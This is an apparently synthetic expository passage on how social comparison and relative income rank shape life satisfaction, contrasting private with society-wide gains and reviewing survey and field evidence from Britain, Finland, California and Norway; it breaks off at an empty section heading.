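# Social comparison and relative standing in predicting reactions to society-wide change

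## Why a gain for one person differs from a gain for everyone

People who have to judge a proposed future often do it by imagining themselves living in it. Take a woman who earns $50,000 a year, which puts her exactly in the middle of her country's incomes, and suppose someone asks her how satisfied she would be on $100,000. She thinks about what the money would change: a flat near a better school, a safer car, no more arithmetic at the end of the month. She answers that she would be a good deal more satisfied than she is now. Then she hears the rest of the proposal. Everyone else's income will double too. The country really will produce twice as much, so rising prices won't simply eat the raise, but she will still be the median earner. (The figures are those that the economist Robert Frank uses in *The Easterlin Paradox Revisited* (2012).)

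Parts of her answer now look doubtful. The families who could outbid her for the flat near the good school still can. If she was also picturing the pleasure of having moved up in the world, she won't get it, because she hasn't moved up relative to others. The safer car, though, is as safe as before.

There are two separate questions here: how she would feel living on $100,000 among people whose incomes had all doubled, and whether her first answer took those people into account. If satisfaction depends only on what a person can buy, she could have forgotten about everyone else and still answered correctly. But if it depends heavily on how she compares with others, forgetting them would lead her to expect to be more satisfied than she would be.

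Evidence on one question therefore doesn't settle the other. A survey showing that people mind their neighbours' incomes would leave open whether they know this about themselves and allow for it. Even if an experiment showed that people ignore their competitors when making predictions, those competitors might make little difference to how anyone feels in daily life.

If comparison matters, imagining a raise for oneself alone leads people to overestimate how good a general raise will feel. Similarly, a person who imagines her own salary cut in half while everyone else's stays the same will probably overestimate how much a general halving would hurt.

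### The basic terms

Psychologists call the woman's answer an affective forecast, a prediction of how someone will feel, or how satisfied they will be, in a future situation. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research group, divides such a prediction into four components: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. The woman is probably right that more money would be welcome, but the other people's raises make it uncertain how strong her good feeling would be and how long it would last.

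Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that people commonly make forecasts of this kind and act on them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* gives the example of someone deciding whether to have a child, who weighs the cost and the effect on their career but also tries to imagine how being a parent will feel.

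A private gain is an improvement that one person receives while the people around them stay as they were. A shared gain is an improvement that everyone in the society receives at about the same time. Treating a shared gain as many private gains added together is an example of the fallacy of composition, because what is true of each member of a group taken singly need not be true of the group. For example, one spectator who stands up at a football match sees better, but when the whole stand gets up, hardly anyone sees better.

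Easterlin (1974), in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, applied the idea to income by supposing that a person's happiness depends only on the ratio of their spending to the national average. Raising one person's income would then make that person happier, but raising everyone's in the same proportion would change nothing. Easterlin called this version too simple, and few people would defend it as it stands. It is useful as one extreme, the other being that nobody's satisfaction depends on anyone else's income.

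Most real changes fall between private and shared. A new medical treatment may reach people who can pay for it ten years before it reaches everyone else. A raise for every worker in a factory is shared among the workers but private relative to the rest of the town. Whether it feels shared or private to the workers depends on whom they compare their pay with.

Relative standing is a person's position compared with others, measured by a ratio, a gap or a rank. The choice of measure matters because when all incomes double, every ratio and rank stays the same, but the gap in dollars between the woman and her richer neighbour doubles. The reference group is the set of people with whom someone compares their own situation. Easterlin quotes Karl Marx's example of a small house that satisfies its owner as long as the houses around it are equally small. Once a palace goes up next door, the same house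 seems like a hut.

Frank had a similar experience as a young volunteer teacher in a Nepalese village, where he lived in two rooms with no plumbing or electricity. The house was nicer than most of his colleagues had, and he was proud to entertain guests there. He says a teacher living in the same two rooms in an American city would feel ashamed of them. Americans expect a home in the city to have a bathroom because other people's homes have one, so even shame at lacking a bathroom is partly a matter of comparison, though living there without one is also awkward.

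A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends strongly on how it compares with what others have. Frank's example is a suit for a job interview. A candidate in a $600 suit looks well dressed if the others wear $200 suits, but less so if they wear $1,200 suits. Schools are a harder and more important case. Parents want a good school, but "good" mostly means better than the others, so only half of a country's children can attend schools in the top half, however rich the country gets.

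The school example also shows that relative standing can matter without any envy. The woman whose income doubled may be delighted for her neighbours, but her child is still no closer to the good school, because the neighbours can bid more for the flats around it. Other people's incomes can separately affect her through pride, shame and envy. A forecast may leave out either the competition for something scarce or these feelings.

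By contrast, clean drinking water keeps a family healthy whether or not the next street has it. Easterlin (2003), in *Explaining happiness*, classifies goods as positional or nonpositional by whether social comparison affects their usefulness to their owner. A single purchase often has both kinds of value. The flat near the school also provides shelter, and other people's raises don't reduce that part of its value.

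### Life satisfaction, momentary feeling and the Cantril ladder

So far, "feel" has referred both to how a person felt during an afternoon, such as cheerful, bored or in pain, and to how she rates her life as a whole. The overall rating is called life satisfaction and is usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, observe that economists have tended to use "happiness" and "life satisfaction" interchangeably, although questions about happiness are closer to measuring feeling and questions about satisfaction are closer to measuring evaluation.

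The distinction between mood and life ratings matters because people need a standard to rate their lives, and other people's lives are an obvious one, whereas they can laugh at dinner without any standard. Comparison can also affect mood, as when a colleague's promotion spoils an evening, but rating a life invites it more openly. A shared gain could therefore make daily life more pleasant without changing people's ratings, or the reverse, so a claim that some change "made people happier" is incomplete until readers know which of the two the researcher asked about.

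Much of the international evidence comes from one rating question, the Cantril ladder. The social researcher Hadley Cantril published it in 1965 after surveys in 14 countries. His interviewers first asked people to describe their wishes and hopes, and what their future would look like in the best possible light. They then asked about fears and worries. After that, they showed people a picture of a ladder and asked where on it they stood.

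The polling company Gallup asks a shorter form of the question in a survey of more than 150 countries. People imagine a ladder with steps from zero at the bottom to 10 at the top. The top step represents "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step "the worst possible life for you". They then say on which step they "personally feel" they stand "at this time". Economists often report the answers simply as happiness. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), for instance, does this and uses no other measure of happiness.

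Each respondent decides what the two ends of the ladder mean, which is why Cantril called the scale "self-anchoring". The wording doesn't mention other people, but a person's idea of the best possible life may depend a good deal on the lives she has seen. If everyone around her grows richer, the life she pictures at the top may improve too, and a 6 after the change may not mean the same as a 6 before it.

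Gallup also asks a second question: "On which step do you think you will stand about five years from now?" The answer is an affective forecast, and it is unclear how people make it. Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, argues that they judge the future by the standards they hold today. On his account, a person who expects a higher income in five years tells the interviewer how she would feel now if she already had it. His argument is about rising aspirations in general, and comparison with others is only one cause of them, but it fits the woman in the example fairly well. She first predicted how she would feel earning $100,000 in a country where the typical person earns $50,000, which was not the change she was offered.

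Even a perfect forecast of satisfaction would not settle which outcome people would prefer. Frank imagines two parallel universes, identical except that everyone in the second has twice the income. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the median earner is equally happy in both. But people in the richer universe spend more on protecting the environment, so all of them live longer and healthier lives. Frank thinks a person would without question prefer the richer universe.

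A longer life contains more total satisfaction, but a survey measures only how satisfied people are when they answer it. Frank gives the example of a 45-year-old whose healthy life will now last until 90 instead of 80. Asked how satisfied she is with her life these days, she might give the same answer she would have given without the extra ten years, yet it would be strange to conclude that those years are worth nothing to her. Whether a shared gain raises satisfaction is relevant to whether it is worth having, but doesn't determine it.

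### Why this matters to someone reviewing a plan

A reviewer here is a person who judges whether a proposed plan would have a good outcome before anyone carries it out. The reviewer might be an official reading a tax reform, or someone checking an AI system's plan for a whole economy. If the plan is far-reaching, the reviewer is in the same position as the woman with the doubled income, except that the reviewer's answer affects everybody.

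The reviewer can draw mostly on memories of private gains, such as a promotion, a bigger house or the end of a debt, which came while other people stayed roughly where they were. Whole societies do change within a lifetime, but usually slowly, and a slow change that reaches everyone leaves few people in the old circumstances to compare with. The experiences that come to mind most easily are therefore poor guides to a shared gain. Coleman describes imagined futures as egocentric and neglectful of context, which would make matters worse, because a shared gain changes the context. The problem arises whoever wrote the plan, but a plan from an AI system may well propose changes larger than anything the reviewer has lived through.

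The reviewer can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has heard that happiness is all relative may discount clean water and ten more years of healthy life, as if these, like expensive suits, were worth much less to each person once everyone had them.

How serious either error is depends first on how relative standing affects well-being. Whether people compare themselves by ratio, gap or rank determines how a general improvement changes their standing. It then depends on who belongs to the reference group, because a gain that misses those people is still a private one, and on which goods the plan would provide, because some keep their value when everyone has them. If comparison does turn out to be important, the remaining question is why forecasters would overlook something so familiar.

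Economic growth is the closest thing to a test on whole societies, and its best-known result is the Easterlin paradox. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defines this as the finding that richer people and richer countries are happier at a given time, but growth in income and growth in happiness are not significantly related over the long run. The finding is hard to interpret because people in a richer country may feel no better than before, or they may feel better but rate their lives more strictly. Surveys also cannot settle whether a loss of relative standing should count against a plan when nobody ends up with less. A reviewer needs at least a provisional view on both questions before deciding how far to trust the thought "I would love to have that."

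## How relative standing enters well-being: ratios, gaps and ranks

Economists usually represent comparison with one extra term in an equation. Call a person's income y, and let m stand for the average of ln(income) in her reference group, where ln is the natural logarithm. Her life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, is then

well-being = a × ln(y) + b × (ln(y) − m)

plus whatever health, work, family and the rest contribute. The absolute weight, a, is how strongly her well-being responds to her own income as such, and the comparison weight, b, is how strongly it responds to her income relative to the reference group. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, build their review of the field on nearly the same equation.

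The logarithm makes equal percentage changes in income count equally. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds ln(2), about 0.69, and so does going from $50,000 to $100,000. An increase of one log unit means multiplying income by about 2.7. An extra thousand dollars therefore matters less to someone who already has a lot. Oparina and colleagues plotted ladder scores against income in Gallup's worldwide data and found that the logarithm fits well for the poorer three-quarters of respondents but underpredicts the scores of most of the richest quarter.

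Suppose the woman's income rises by one log unit and nobody else's changes. The first term grows by a. Her reference group is large, so m stays the same and the second term grows by b. This private gain raises her well-being by a + b. If everyone's income rises by one log unit, m also rises by one, so ln(y) − m stays the same and the shared gain raises her well-being by only a. If everyone except her gets the raise, her well-being falls by b even though her income hasn't changed.

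The equation also covers raises that go to only part of her reference group. If a fraction p of the group gets the same percentage raise as she does, then for each log unit of the raise, m rises by p and her raise is worth a + b × (1 − p). If a factory worker compares his pay half with his workmates' and half with the rest of the town's, a raise for the whole factory is worth a + b/2 to him per log unit.

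If everyone in a country compares themselves with the whole country, the comparison terms add up to zero, because the gaps above the average cancel the gaps below it. Clark and colleagues describe status in this model as a zero-sum game. Comparison can therefore matter a great deal to each person without affecting the country's average well-being, which depends only on a.

### A worked example

Oparina and colleagues compared people within the same country and year and found that one log unit of household income goes with about 0.40 more points on the ladder (0.403 after adjusting for age, sex, unemployment, education, marital status and health, and 0.454 without those adjustments). If we take 0.40 as a + b, doubling one person's income while everyone else's stays the same adds 0.40 × 0.69, or about 0.28 points out of 10.

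The effect of a shared doubling depends on how the 0.40 is split between a and b. If b is 0.20, a is also 0.20, and a shared doubling adds about 0.14 points, half the effect of a private one. If b is 0.35, a is only 0.05, and a shared doubling adds about 0.03 points. A reviewer who judged a shared doubling by imagining a private one would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of two in the first case and eight in the second. These splits are illustrative, and the 0.40 gives no reason to prefer either.

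Even the private effect is modest. In the same regression, unemployed people are 0.45 points lower on the ladder than others with the same income, and doubling their income would not close that gap. The total may also be smaller than 0.40. Oparina and colleagues analysed surveys that follow the same British, Australian and German people over the years. Tracking each person over time gave slopes between a quarter and a half of those from comparing different people in the same surveys.

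Under the equation, doubling everyone's income adds as much to well-being in a poor country as in a rich one, which is a strong assumption. Clark and colleagues also draw a version in which the benefit of buying more falls towards zero as income rises, while the benefit of standing above others doesn't. In that version, people in a very rich country would still gain noticeably from a raise that only they received, but hardly at all from one that everyone received.

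The same algebra can describe how people get used to money. If m stands for the woman's own income over the past few years, a raise is worth a + b at first and only a once the higher income has become normal. So the benefit of a private gain may also fade, and someone who thinks back to the first months after a promotion may be remembering the larger value.

### Why data from one country give only the sum

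The equation can be rearranged as (a + b) × ln(y) − b × m. If people compare themselves with their whole country, m is the same for everyone interviewed there in a given year, so the last term shifts all their scores by the same amount. A researcher who compares richer with poorer people in that group therefore finds a slope of a + b, but can't separate a from b. The slope would be 0.40 both in a country where only absolute income matters (a = 0.40, b = 0) and in one where only comparison matters (a = 0, b = 0.40).

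More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the parts of the sum. Oparina and colleagues had about 1.5 million interviews, and fifteen million would only have let them measure the sum more precisely. Barrington-Leigh (2013), in *Quantity or quantile*, makes the general point that researchers can't estimate the effect of a reference group when it is so broad that they have no variation to use.

Researchers can get round this in two ways. They can compare countries, or the same country at different times, but then much besides income differs. Or they can assume that people compare themselves with smaller groups, such as neighbours or people of the same age, whose average incomes do vary within a country. In a regression that includes both incomes, the coefficient on a person's own income is a + b and the coefficient on the group's is −b. Clark and colleagues cite British data on job satisfaction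 and Canadian data on life satisfaction in which the two coefficients are equal and opposite, which would put a at about zero. Testing whether other people's incomes caused the differences in satisfaction requires studies in which those incomes change for reasons unconnected with the person answering.

Smaller reference groups also complicate the interpretation of the 0.40. Rich people tend to have rich neighbours and colleagues, and comparison with them offsets part of the benefit of a higher income. If the reference group's average is, say, 0.3 log units higher for every log unit of a person's own income, a regression that leaves the group out gives a slope of a + 0.7b. In that case 0.40 underestimates the effect of a private gain, which raises a person's own income but not the reference group's.

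### Averages, gaps and ranks

So far comparison has meant distance from a group average. A common alternative is relative deprivation, for which economists add up only the gaps between a person's income and each higher income. A simpler measure is rank, the share of the other people in the group who earn less, which runs from 0 for the lowest earner to 1 for the highest. Rank doesn't depend on how much more or less the others earn.

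Psychologists came to the idea of rank through experiments on how people judge quantities such as weight and pitch, where a stimulus seems heavy or high depending on what else is in the set. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, the judgment is a weighted average of an item's rank and its position between the lowest and highest values in the set. An income a third of the way from the lowest to the highest scores 0.33 on position, however many people earn less.

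In this example, a group of five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $80,000 and $120,000. The table shows where the $50,000 earner stands on each measure before and after three different changes.

| Measure | Now | All incomes double | Everyone gets $30,000 more | Top earner gets $100,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income as a share of the average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Sum of gaps to higher incomes | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
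| Rank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Range-frequency value, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

When all five incomes double, the sum of the gaps between them also doubles, while the ratios and ranks stay the same. Someone who minds gaps in dollars would therefore feel more deprived after the doubling. A shared gain is worth less than *a* to her, and might even leave her worse off. If she minds gaps only as a proportion of income, the doubling does not make her feel more deprived.

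An equal payment to everyone brings the woman's income closer to the average as a ratio. But her standing falls slightly under the basic equation, which averages logarithms, because the poorest incomes grow most in percentage terms. A windfall for the richest person alone lowers her standing on every measure except rank.

On a pure rank account, the value of a private gain also depends on how many people it moves someone past. If she alone goes from $50,000 to $75,000, she overtakes nobody and her standing doesn't change. Another $10,000 would take her past one person and raise her rank to 0.75. In a real country almost any raise would move her past somebody, but the number depends on how many people have incomes in that range. Incomes are more crowded towards the bottom, so each extra dollar raises rank by less as income grows. The logarithm of income follows the same pattern, which makes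 the rank and logarithmic accounts hard to tell apart.

### Tests of rank against income

In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) tried to separate the effect of income rank from that of income itself, using surveys from 1997 to 2004 in which about 12,000 British adults rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Rank predicted satisfaction when income was left out of the regression. The highest earner was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest, after adjustment for age, education, health and other factors. The logarithm of income also predicted satisfaction when rank was left out. With both in the regression, the rank coefficient was 0.30 and the income coefficient was practically zero.

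Boyce and colleagues then grouped people by region, by age, and by sex and education together. In each case, rank within the group predicted satisfaction, and neither absolute income nor the group's average income improved the prediction. People also seemed to compare themselves more with higher earners than with lower ones, with each higher earner counting about 1.75 times as much as each lower one.

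The regression with rank explained only slightly more of the variation in life satisfaction than the regression with income, though (8.38% versus 8.26%). A follow-up note, *Additional analyses*, weakens the result further. The rank coefficient drops from 0.30 to about 0.06 when the same person's better and worse years are compared, and it is no longer statistically significant when region is the reference group. In some of the other models, the group's average income has an effect of its own, which a pure rank account doesn't predict.

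Part of the original 0.30 therefore probably reflects lasting differences between people, such as temperament. But 0.06 may be too low, because reported incomes contain errors, and errors make up a larger share of year-to-year changes in income than of the differences between rich and poor.

*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) reports that within countries, the correlation between income and income rank averages 0.97 across the 109 countries studied. The researchers therefore pooled Gallup interviews with more than 90,000 people from all these countries. The same income can rank high in one country and low in another, so the correlation in the pooled data falls to 0.50 and a regression can more easily separate the two. But countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers adjusted for some of these, including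 health spending, unemployment, urbanisation and inequality.

In the 2023–2024 data, moving from the bottom to the top of the national income ranking was associated with a score 0.97 points higher on the Cantril ladder. For comparison, unemployed people scored 0.58 points lower than full-time employees. The coefficient on log income was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Rank, but not log income, also significantly predicted positive feelings, negative feelings and where people expected to stand on the ladder in five years. Earlier survey rounds gave similar results, except 2017–2018.

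The confidence interval for the income coefficient runs from −0.13 to 0.27, so a, the value of a shared gain, could be zero, but it could also be 0.05 or 0.20, as in the worked example. The regression also holds health spending constant. Richer countries spend more on health, so this adjustment removes one of the ways in which shared growth could improve people's lives. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left out the country-level adjustments, absolute income became significant.

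That choice may help explain why other researchers read Gallup's surveys differently. In *Two Happiness Puzzles*, Deaton and Stone (2013) reject the idea that only relative income matters for life evaluations, in the United States or elsewhere, but allow that relative income may affect day-to-day feelings.

The rank result also depends on how researchers measure income. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted household income for household size, rank was no longer significantly associated with well-being. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see and talk about, and people rarely talk about income per household member. This is plausible, but Boyce and colleagues also adjusted for household size and still found that rank was the better predictor.

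Rank might also predict well-being better than other income measures because it contains less measurement error, even if rank isn't what people care about. Barrington-Leigh, who found in earlier Gallup data that rank predicts well-being better than log income within countries, especially richer ones, notes that many errors in measuring income disappear when researchers convert it to ranks. For example, leaving out taxes or home-grown food may misstate everyone's income but leave the order more or less intact.

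### Tests of rank against deprivation

To test rank against relative deprivation, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used a formula that weights each other person by how far their income is from one's own. If distance makes no difference, the formula reduces to plain rank. If people with much higher incomes count more, it behaves like relative deprivation. They fitted the formula separately for each country, and plain rank was the best model in 79 of the 88 countries with usable estimates. They also found little consistent evidence that people compare themselves more with those above them than with those below, in contrast to the British result.

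This is reasonable evidence against the idea that people add up dollar gaps across the whole nation, so the column of the table in which doubling everyone's income doubles their deprivation is less of a concern. The evidence isn't decisive, because the method for choosing between models penalises extra complexity and most countries had only 1,000 to 3,000 respondents, so a moderate effect of distance could go unnoticed. The researchers also dropped incomes in the top and bottom 5%, as is common practice, which removed most of the largest gaps.

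The rank effect varied a lot between countries. In countries with the lowest scores for civic engagement (community involvement and willingness to volunteer and help others), the top and bottom of the income ranking differed by 1.69 points. In those with the highest scores, they differed by 0.34 points. The difference was 0.61 points in the least materialistic countries and 1.86 in the most materialistic. A country's income inequality had no consistent influence on the effect.

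Quispe-Torreblanca concludes in *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide, but social capital can buffer its effects* (University of Oxford, 2026) that the psychological consequences of income rank "are not inevitable". If so, b isn't fixed by human nature, and a plan that changed community life might change it. But the evidence is a comparison between countries at one time. Countries with many volunteers may also have secure jobs or good public services, which would make a low income easier to live with whether or not anyone volunteered. Individuals with higher civic engagement also showed a weaker link between rank and well-being, though the difference was smaller, at 46%. The researchers suspect that a trait such as optimism might explain both the engagement and the satisfaction.

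### Perceived status and its causes

Researchers calculate income rank, but people may not know their own. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues mention evidence that people systematically underestimate it. If comparison works through where people think they stand, perceived status should predict well-being better than income does.

*The association between objective and subjective socioeconomic standing and subjective well-being* (Tan, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) combined 357 studies with over 2.3 million participants. Many of the studies measured perceived status with the MacArthur ladder, a drawing with ten rungs. The people with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs are at the top, and respondents mark where they stand in their country. Unlike the similar-looking Cantril ladder, it requires respondents to compare themselves directly with other people.

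Perceived status had a correlation of 0.22 with well-being, against 0.16 for objective status (income and education). This gap supports the comparison account less than it first appears to, because it comes from education, whose correlation was only 0.12. Income alone had a correlation of 0.23, about the same as the MacArthur ladder. None of these correlations is large. At 0.22, perceived status accounts for about 5% of the differences in well-being.

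Even the 0.22 probably overstates how much status affects well-being. People who answer both questions in the same sitting may tend to choose high or low numbers whatever the question, and Tan and colleagues found that this kind of shared method explains part of the association. Mood and temperament are a more serious problem. A person in good spirits may rate both her status and her satisfaction with life higher, and a person with a gloomy temperament may rate both lower for decades. Perceived status and happiness would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

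Tan and colleagues also found that perceived status statistically accounts for part of the link between objective status and well-being. Money may raise people's sense of their position, which in turn makes them happier. But happier people, who on average have somewhat more money, may also view their own standing more favorably, which would produce roughly the same pattern. Correlations from a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

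Calculated income rank is harder for mood to distort because it doesn't depend on where people think they stand. But cheerful and healthy people may earn more because they are cheerful and healthy, and Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues state that their estimates don't establish causes. High earners also tend to have safer and more independent work, which could make them more satisfied even if they never compared their pay with anyone else's.

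A link between rank and satisfaction also doesn't show whether people mind being low in the order or mind being outbid, like the woman who wants the flat near the good school. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the value of a shared gain, since a general doubling changes neither her status nor her bidding position. It matters a lot for reducing b, because a friendlier neighbourhood might ease the shame of having less than others but wouldn't help her get the flat.

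## Whose gains matter: reference groups and field evidence

The comparison equation can't be used to predict anything without first choosing whose incomes go into m, the reference group's average. The choice hardly matters when the change is uniform. If every income in a country rises by the same percentage, m rises by that percentage whether the median earner compares herself with her colleagues, the people on her street or the whole country, so the gain is worth a in each case.

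Few plans are that uniform. A plan might reach the cities five years before the countryside, or raise nurses' pay but not teachers'. A farmer will mind the cities' head start if he compares his income with city incomes, but not if he compares himself only with other farmers. The choice of group also matters if people compare themselves with foreigners or with themselves ten years ago, because no national plan can make either richer. Researchers can't estimate b without getting the group roughly right.

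### From soldiers to factory workers

The psychologist Herbert Hyman introduced the term "reference group" in *The Psychology of Status* (1942), but the best-known early evidence came from surveys of US Army troops during the Second World War, which Samuel Stouffer and colleagues reported in *The American Soldier* (1949). Men in the Air Corps, where promotion was quick, were less happy with their chances of promotion than men in the Military Police, where it was slow. Stouffer reasoned that an airman who was still a private saw plenty of men like himself who had moved up, while a military policeman saw very few.

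This explanation works only if soldiers compared themselves with men in their own branch. If the military policemen had compared themselves with men in the Air Corps, they should have been the discontented ones. Robert Merton and Alice Kitt pointed out in *Contributions to the Theory of Reference Group Behavior* (1950) that Stouffer's team had used different comparison groups to explain different findings. A married draftee, for example, might compare himself with unmarried comrades or with married friends who were still civilians. Merton and Kitt wanted a theory of which group people use and when, because a researcher who picks the group after seeing the result can explain almost any result.

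The British sociologist W. G. Runciman asked why large inequalities often cause so little resentment. For *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), he surveyed people in England and Wales about who was doing better than they were. Manual workers tended to name people whose lives were close to their own, such as other manual workers with more overtime or fewer children to feed, and seldom named managers or professionals. On Runciman's account, a factory worker can live in a very unequal country and feel only the small part of its inequality that lies between him and the people he compares himself with.

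### Whom people say they compare themselves with

In *Who Compares to Whom?* (2010), Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik examined whose earnings Europeans compare with their own. About 19,000 people in paid work could choose colleagues, family members, friends, others or nobody. According to Kudrna's *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being* (2023), most people chose colleagues or said that they didn't compare, and those who thought such comparisons important were less happy. Comparing may make people unhappy, but it's just as plausible that people who are already unhappy at work think more about what others earn.

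People may also compare themselves with others without noticing it or wanting to admit it, so Kudrna preferred to identify the comparison groups from the data. Using surveys of more than 30,000 British and American adults, she built over 300 measures of other people's income, wealth, education and employment, and ran nearly 800 statistical models to see which measures were associated with well-being. Well-being was consistently associated with the circumstances of neighbours of a similar age and with people's own impression of where they stood in "society", but not with the circumstances of neighbours in general. A search this wide will produce some associations by chance, and the British survey covers only older people, who may be unusually inclined to compare themselves with others their age. Still, the result fits Runciman's view that people compare themselves with neighbours only if those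 neighbours seem comparable.

### What happens when people learn their rank

A cleaner method is to change what people know about their position without changing their incomes. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) did this in Finland in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* They worked with the national statistics office to invite 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to an online survey, and about 6,600 took part. Participants guessed what share of people earned less than they did in each of five groups: their occupation, education level, birth year, municipality and the whole country. A control group then received no further information. The other participants in the main experiment learned their true rank in one of the five groups, chosen at random.

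Nine in ten participants underestimated their national rank, by 22 percentage points on average, and seven in ten underestimated their rank within their occupation. Learning their true rank was therefore good news for most of them, and Xu and colleagues could measure how satisfaction varied with the size of the surprise.

Some participants could choose which rank to learn, and *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports their choices. The table lists these choices beside the effects of the randomly assigned information. Each effect is how much more the information raised satisfaction, in standard deviations, for each extra 10 percentage points by which someone's true rank exceeded their guess.

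| Group | Share who chose to learn this rank | Effect on satisfaction with income | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 45.1% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Education | about 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Birth year | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Municipality | 9.7% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Whole country | 5.4% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Learning one's rank in each of the four narrower groups had a clear effect on satisfaction with income. For someone who had placed herself 20 points too low among people with her level of education, learning her true rank raised satisfaction with income by about 0.08 standard deviations. For someone who had guessed correctly, seeing her rank lowered it by an estimated 0.12, a drop just short of statistical significance. The 0.20 in the table is the difference between these two changes. The effects on life satisfaction were smaller. Only the effect for occupation was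 statistically significant, and it lost significance when Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. When they pooled all five groups, rank information had a statistically significant effect on life satisfaction, but still a smaller one than on satisfaction with income.

The gap between those two columns matters for estimating b. Income is only one part of life, so a person can be annoyed about her pay and still rate her life an 8. Studies of pay satisfaction, which are common, will therefore tend to exaggerate how much comparison matters for life as a whole. But the Finnish estimates for life satisfaction are imprecise enough that some of the true effects could be as large as those for income.

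The zeros in the last row are surprising because national income rank predicted ladder scores in the worldwide data. Both findings can be right, since a person who ranks high in the country usually also ranks high in her town and her occupation. National rank in an ordinary survey may therefore reflect narrower ranks that she actually notices. Still, people in Finland who received national information were about 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with their income than the control group, regardless of how much the information surprised them. Nearly all of them had received good news, so the statistical model may not have clearly separated an effect of the news in general from an effect of its size.

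Metsälampi and colleagues also asked the people who could choose a rank why they had chosen it. About 32% suspected that their rank was low and wanted to check, twice as many as suspected that it was high, and 20% expected to use the information. Several of those who chose occupation mentioned salary negotiations or looking for another job. So people in Finland, and perhaps in Clark and Senik's survey too, may compare themselves with colleagues as much because the information is useful as out of pride or envy.

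Yamamura (2021), in *Where Do I Rank?*, ran a similar experiment in Japan, but asked the same people about their well-being before and after. Some 2,300 respondents learned their income rank within their prefecture, age group and education level, all together. Learning their ranks raised reported happiness and life satisfaction among higher-ranked people relative to lower-ranked people. Yet the information lowered well-being overall, and people who scored high on trust and reciprocity didn't gain from learning that they ranked high. The overall decline suggests that comparison does more than shift satisfaction from low-ranked to high-ranked people.

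### Salaries and tax records online

In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, put the pay of the state's public employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, then surveyed all employees there a few days later. They matched 6,411 respondents to salary records. The e-mail raised use of the site from 19% to nearly 50%. At the one campus where the survey asked what people had looked up, 87% of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

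Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction with work and pay by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Employees above the median showed no change in either. These effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and rank within the department predicted them better than the pay gap in dollars.

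The effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is an average over everyone who got the e-mail, including the many who never visited the site or had already seen it. For people who looked because of the e-mail, the effect could be up to 3.6 times as large. But only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and getting the first e-mail made people slightly less likely to answer. To check whether its content was the reason, Card and colleagues also sent a dummy e-mail about top administrators' pay. That e-mail reduced responses by a similar amount, so the content of the real one probably wasn't the reason.

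The asymmetric result doesn't fit the basic equation, in which gains and losses of standing cancel out. If people mind being below their colleagues but get nothing from being above them, comparison lowers average satisfaction, and a plan that narrowed the gaps could raise satisfaction without raising anybody's income. Xu and colleagues found little sign of this asymmetry in Finland, but so few Finns overestimated their rank that it was hard to study how people react to learning they rank lower than they thought. It is safest to treat the size of the asymmetry as unknown.

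Norway went further than California in making incomes public. Its tax records had been open since the nineteenth century, but until 2001 seeing a neighbour's income meant going to an office and searching through a book. Then newspapers put the records online, and in the busiest week of the year the sites were more popular than YouTube. Later, apps could rank a user's Facebook friends by income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used Norwegian surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study how this easier access affected the gap in well-being between richer and poorer people.

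The happiness gap widened by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. Nobody randomised the change, so something else around 2001 might have widened the gaps. Perez-Truglia gives three reasons to doubt this. The happiness gap was steady before 2001, widened that year and stayed at the new level for the next twelve years. It grew among people likely to have internet access but not among people unlikely to have it. In Germany, where no such records went online, the corresponding gap in life satisfaction didn't change. Together these make a strong case, though internet users may have differed from other Norwegians in ways that only began to matter after 2001.

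Perez-Truglia estimates from this result that comparison accounted for at least 22% of the happiness Norwegians got from their incomes in the years of easy access. The figure matches simple arithmetic, since if the gap was 100 before and 129 after, the extra 29 is about 22% of the new total. The estimate is a minimum because Norwegians surely compared themselves with one another before 2001 too. In the equation, b would be at least 22% of a + b, so a shared gain would be worth at most 78% of a private one.

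That bound is useful, but it assumes that the websites affected people only through ordinary social comparison. Norwegians also knew that others could now look up their incomes, and this exposure may itself have hurt poorer people. The press reported that children from poorer homes were bullied over their parents' incomes. The link between people's actual and perceived income rank strengthened by only 8.5%, so learning about their own position probably explains just part of the change.

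### When the neighbours get richer

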